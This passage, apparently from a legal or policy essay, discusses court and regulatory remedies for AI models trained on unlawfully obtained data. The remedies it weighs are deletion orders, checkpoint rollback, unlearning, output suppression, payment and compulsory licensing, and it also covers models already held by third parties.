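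This could also distort lawsuits. A person with a small claim could threaten a company's most valuable asset and demand a settlement out of proportion to the harm. Public agencies might use such a threat sparingly, but private claimants have less reason to.

The comparison with disgorgement, in which a wrongdoer gives up its profits, doesn't justify this. Courts limit disgorgement to the profit that the wrong produced. Wilf-Townsend thinks the early FTC cases were probably fair on that measure, because the companies had built specialised models largely from the disputed data. The proposed test would keep deletion for cases like these:

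1. Estimate roughly how much the model is worth and how much of that value came from the unlawful data. If most of it did, deletion is usually appropriate.
2. If not, ask how culpable the company was. Knowing, repeated violations can justify a harsher remedy, while care and good faith count against one.
3. Compare the harm of leaving the model in use with the harm of destroying it, including the effects on customers and the public.
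4. Consider whether something narrower would work, such as a filter, further fine-tuning or unlearning.

The third step resembles how courts treat a building that extends onto a neighbour's land. A court will often let the building stand and make the builder pay if the intrusion is small, the builder didn't know about it, and demolition would be very expensive. It may still order demolition if the harm to the neighbour is serious enough.

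Kaminski replies that valuing the data's contribution could undo some of the remedy's main benefits. Deletion is attractive partly because nobody has to put a price on lost privacy or work out what a company gained. Under the new test, both sides would hire experts to argue over those amounts.

Wilf-Townsend anticipates part of this objection. A court doesn't need a precise figure to see that one novel contributed little to GPT-4, or that Facebook data contributed most of the value of Cambridge Analytica's algorithms. But the objection is much stronger for the cases in between, which include many acquisitions. An acquired firm's logs might be a tiny fraction of the buyer's training data and still supply most of its model's debugging skill, so counting tokens would understate their contribution. A reliable estimate would require retraining the model without the logs, which would already produce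 the clean model the court wanted.

This argument can often matter less if the buyer has kept earlier checkpoints. The "no bad bytes" rule applies only to versions trained on the disputed data. If the buyer added the logs during fine-tuning in March, a court could order it to delete every version since then and let it restart from February's checkpoint. The buyer would lose a few months of training instead of the whole model, and nobody would have to value the logs. Deletion is most disproportionate when the disputed data was used from the start of training or the buyer has discarded its early checkpoints.

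### Models in other people's hands

Christina Lee argues in *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* that an order against one company may fail to reach the model or the wrongdoer. One company may collect the data, another train a general model on it, a third fine-tune that model and a fourth sell the product. Deleting the general model might not affect the company that collected the data, while a hospital that had built an unrelated product on the model could lose that product.

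Lee also points out that regulators use the same remedy both to take away what a company gained from unlawful data and to remove a harmful product from use, whether or not anyone broke the law in making it. The second use is more like a product recall, for which regulators also have milder measures, such as warning labels, repairs, refunds and a halt to production. They could take similar steps for a model that causes harm. These would be less useful for an acquired capability, which may work well and be unlawful only because of where it came from.

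Deletion orders are also less effective when other people have copies of the model. Wilf-Townsend gives the example of Meta's Llama models, whose weights anyone could download. A court could order Meta to delete its own files, but court orders generally do not bind people who weren't parties to the case, so millions of other copies would remain. It's unclear whether a judge should order deletion in such a case. Deletion would do little to end the harm, but refusing to order it might reward the company for having spread the model so widely.

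The FTC's orders only partly address copies of a model that others already have. They cover a company's employees and agents, and anyone else actively working with it who knows about the order. An independent developer who downloaded the model earlier would normally not be covered. Cambridge Analytica was also required to list everyone who had received its data or anything derived from it, which was sensible because the FTC would then have known where to look next. Such a list would work for a model licensed to 20 customers, but not for one that had been published.

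### Whether later removal cures unlawful training

Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026), in *Position: No Retroactive Cure for Infringement during Training*, argue that no change to a finished model can make its training lawful. Even if unlearning or filtering worked perfectly, and the model's answers were statistically identical to those of a model retrained without the disputed works, they think the developer would still be liable, because the infringement was complete when the developer copied the works. Fixing the model afterwards might only reduce the penalty.

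They also argue that the weights may themselves be an unlawful copy. The weights are stable files, and if a machine can reconstruct a protected work from them, a filter that hides the work does not change this. This is a good argument against suppression but a much weaker one against real removal, because a model that matches the retrained reference in both weights and answers contains no more of the work than a model that never saw it.

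They start from the premise that unauthorised training infringes copyright, which the judge in Anthropic's case rejected for the books at issue. They also argue that a developer may have broken a licence or a website's terms, and that some courts have treated the wholesale copying of someone else's costly database as unfair competition. A company that distils a supplier's model in breach of the supplier's terms of service could therefore face a claim even where copyright law allows the training.

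Even if Utsunomiya and colleagues are right about liability for past conduct, a court doesn't have to order the model destroyed, because an injunction mainly concerns what the developer may do next. They themselves recommend returning to a checkpoint from before the disputed material was added and retraining on clean data. Like destroying the model, this would not cancel the original infringement, but it would give the developer a model it could defend.

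Retraining also leaves the developer with its head start. If unlawful logs let a buyer launch a coding agent in March instead of September, retraining without them in December would not undo the six months of extra sales or remove the customers who had signed up. A court could make the buyer hand over the profits from those months, or keep the product off the market for a similar period. Utsunomiya and colleagues cite a 1990 trade-secrets case in which a US appeals court accepted an injunction as a way to eliminate this kind of head start.

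### What each remedy returns to the injured party

The remedies differ in what the injured party gets and in how easily anyone can check that the company has complied:

| Remedy | What the injured party gets | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | An end to the company's use of the model, but no compensation | Sworn statements, storage records and the products still on sale; not whether a hidden copy exists |
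| Unlearning | An end to the data's influence, if it works | Whether the company ran an agreed procedure and how the model does on relearning tests; not complete removal |
| Suppression | Protection from particular outputs | Whether the system blocks the requests tested, for as long as somebody keeps testing |
| Money | Compensation, which a firm could use to rebuild | Whether the company has paid; the right amount is harder to establish |
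| Licensing | Continuing income and perhaps some control | Sales or usage records; not how far each answer drew on the disputed material |

Deletion has the clearest end point, since a company either still has the file or doesn't. Authorities have relied heavily on the company's word that the file is gone. An order could also name each checkpoint, record its cryptographic fingerprint and give an inspector access to the company's storage. The inspector could then confirm that the named files were gone from those systems and that products no longer used them. The inspector would still miss a copy on a disk kept elsewhere, although the threat of prosecution for perjury makes keeping one risky.

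In a private lawsuit, the winner can accept payment instead of enforcing a deletion order. Suppose a model is worth $50 million to the buyer, and the firm whose data it used would accept $5 million to let it survive. Both gain from any payment between those figures, so the firm will probably accept one. Wilf-Townsend considers this fair if most of the model's value comes from the firm's data. If only $1 million of it does, the same bargain looks more like extortion. A public agency can't easily make such a bargain, because it would be selling permission to keep profiting from a violation, and it doesn't know how much the victims value the model's destruction.

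Unlike the order to unwind Meta's purchase of Manus, none of these remedies returns shares, staff or contracts, so none restores an acquired business by itself. Money comes closest, because the founders can use it to hire people and rent computers. But people whose faces or messages trained a model may want an end to its use more than compensation, and courts often struggle to value their loss.

A compulsory licence would let the owner keep the model but require payment. Wilf-Townsend suggests a fee each time a model produces something that closely resembles a protected work, perhaps set above the normal price to encourage the company to prevent such outputs. The court would have to decide how close a resemblance triggers the fee, such as whether a text that is 80% identical should count if one that is 90% identical does.

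A debugging skill would be harder to license this way, because the repaired code need not resemble anything in the acquired firm's logs. The court could instead charge a percentage of the product's revenue, which is easy to audit. But to set the percentage, it would have to estimate how much the logs had contributed, which is the same valuation problem that makes deletion attractive.
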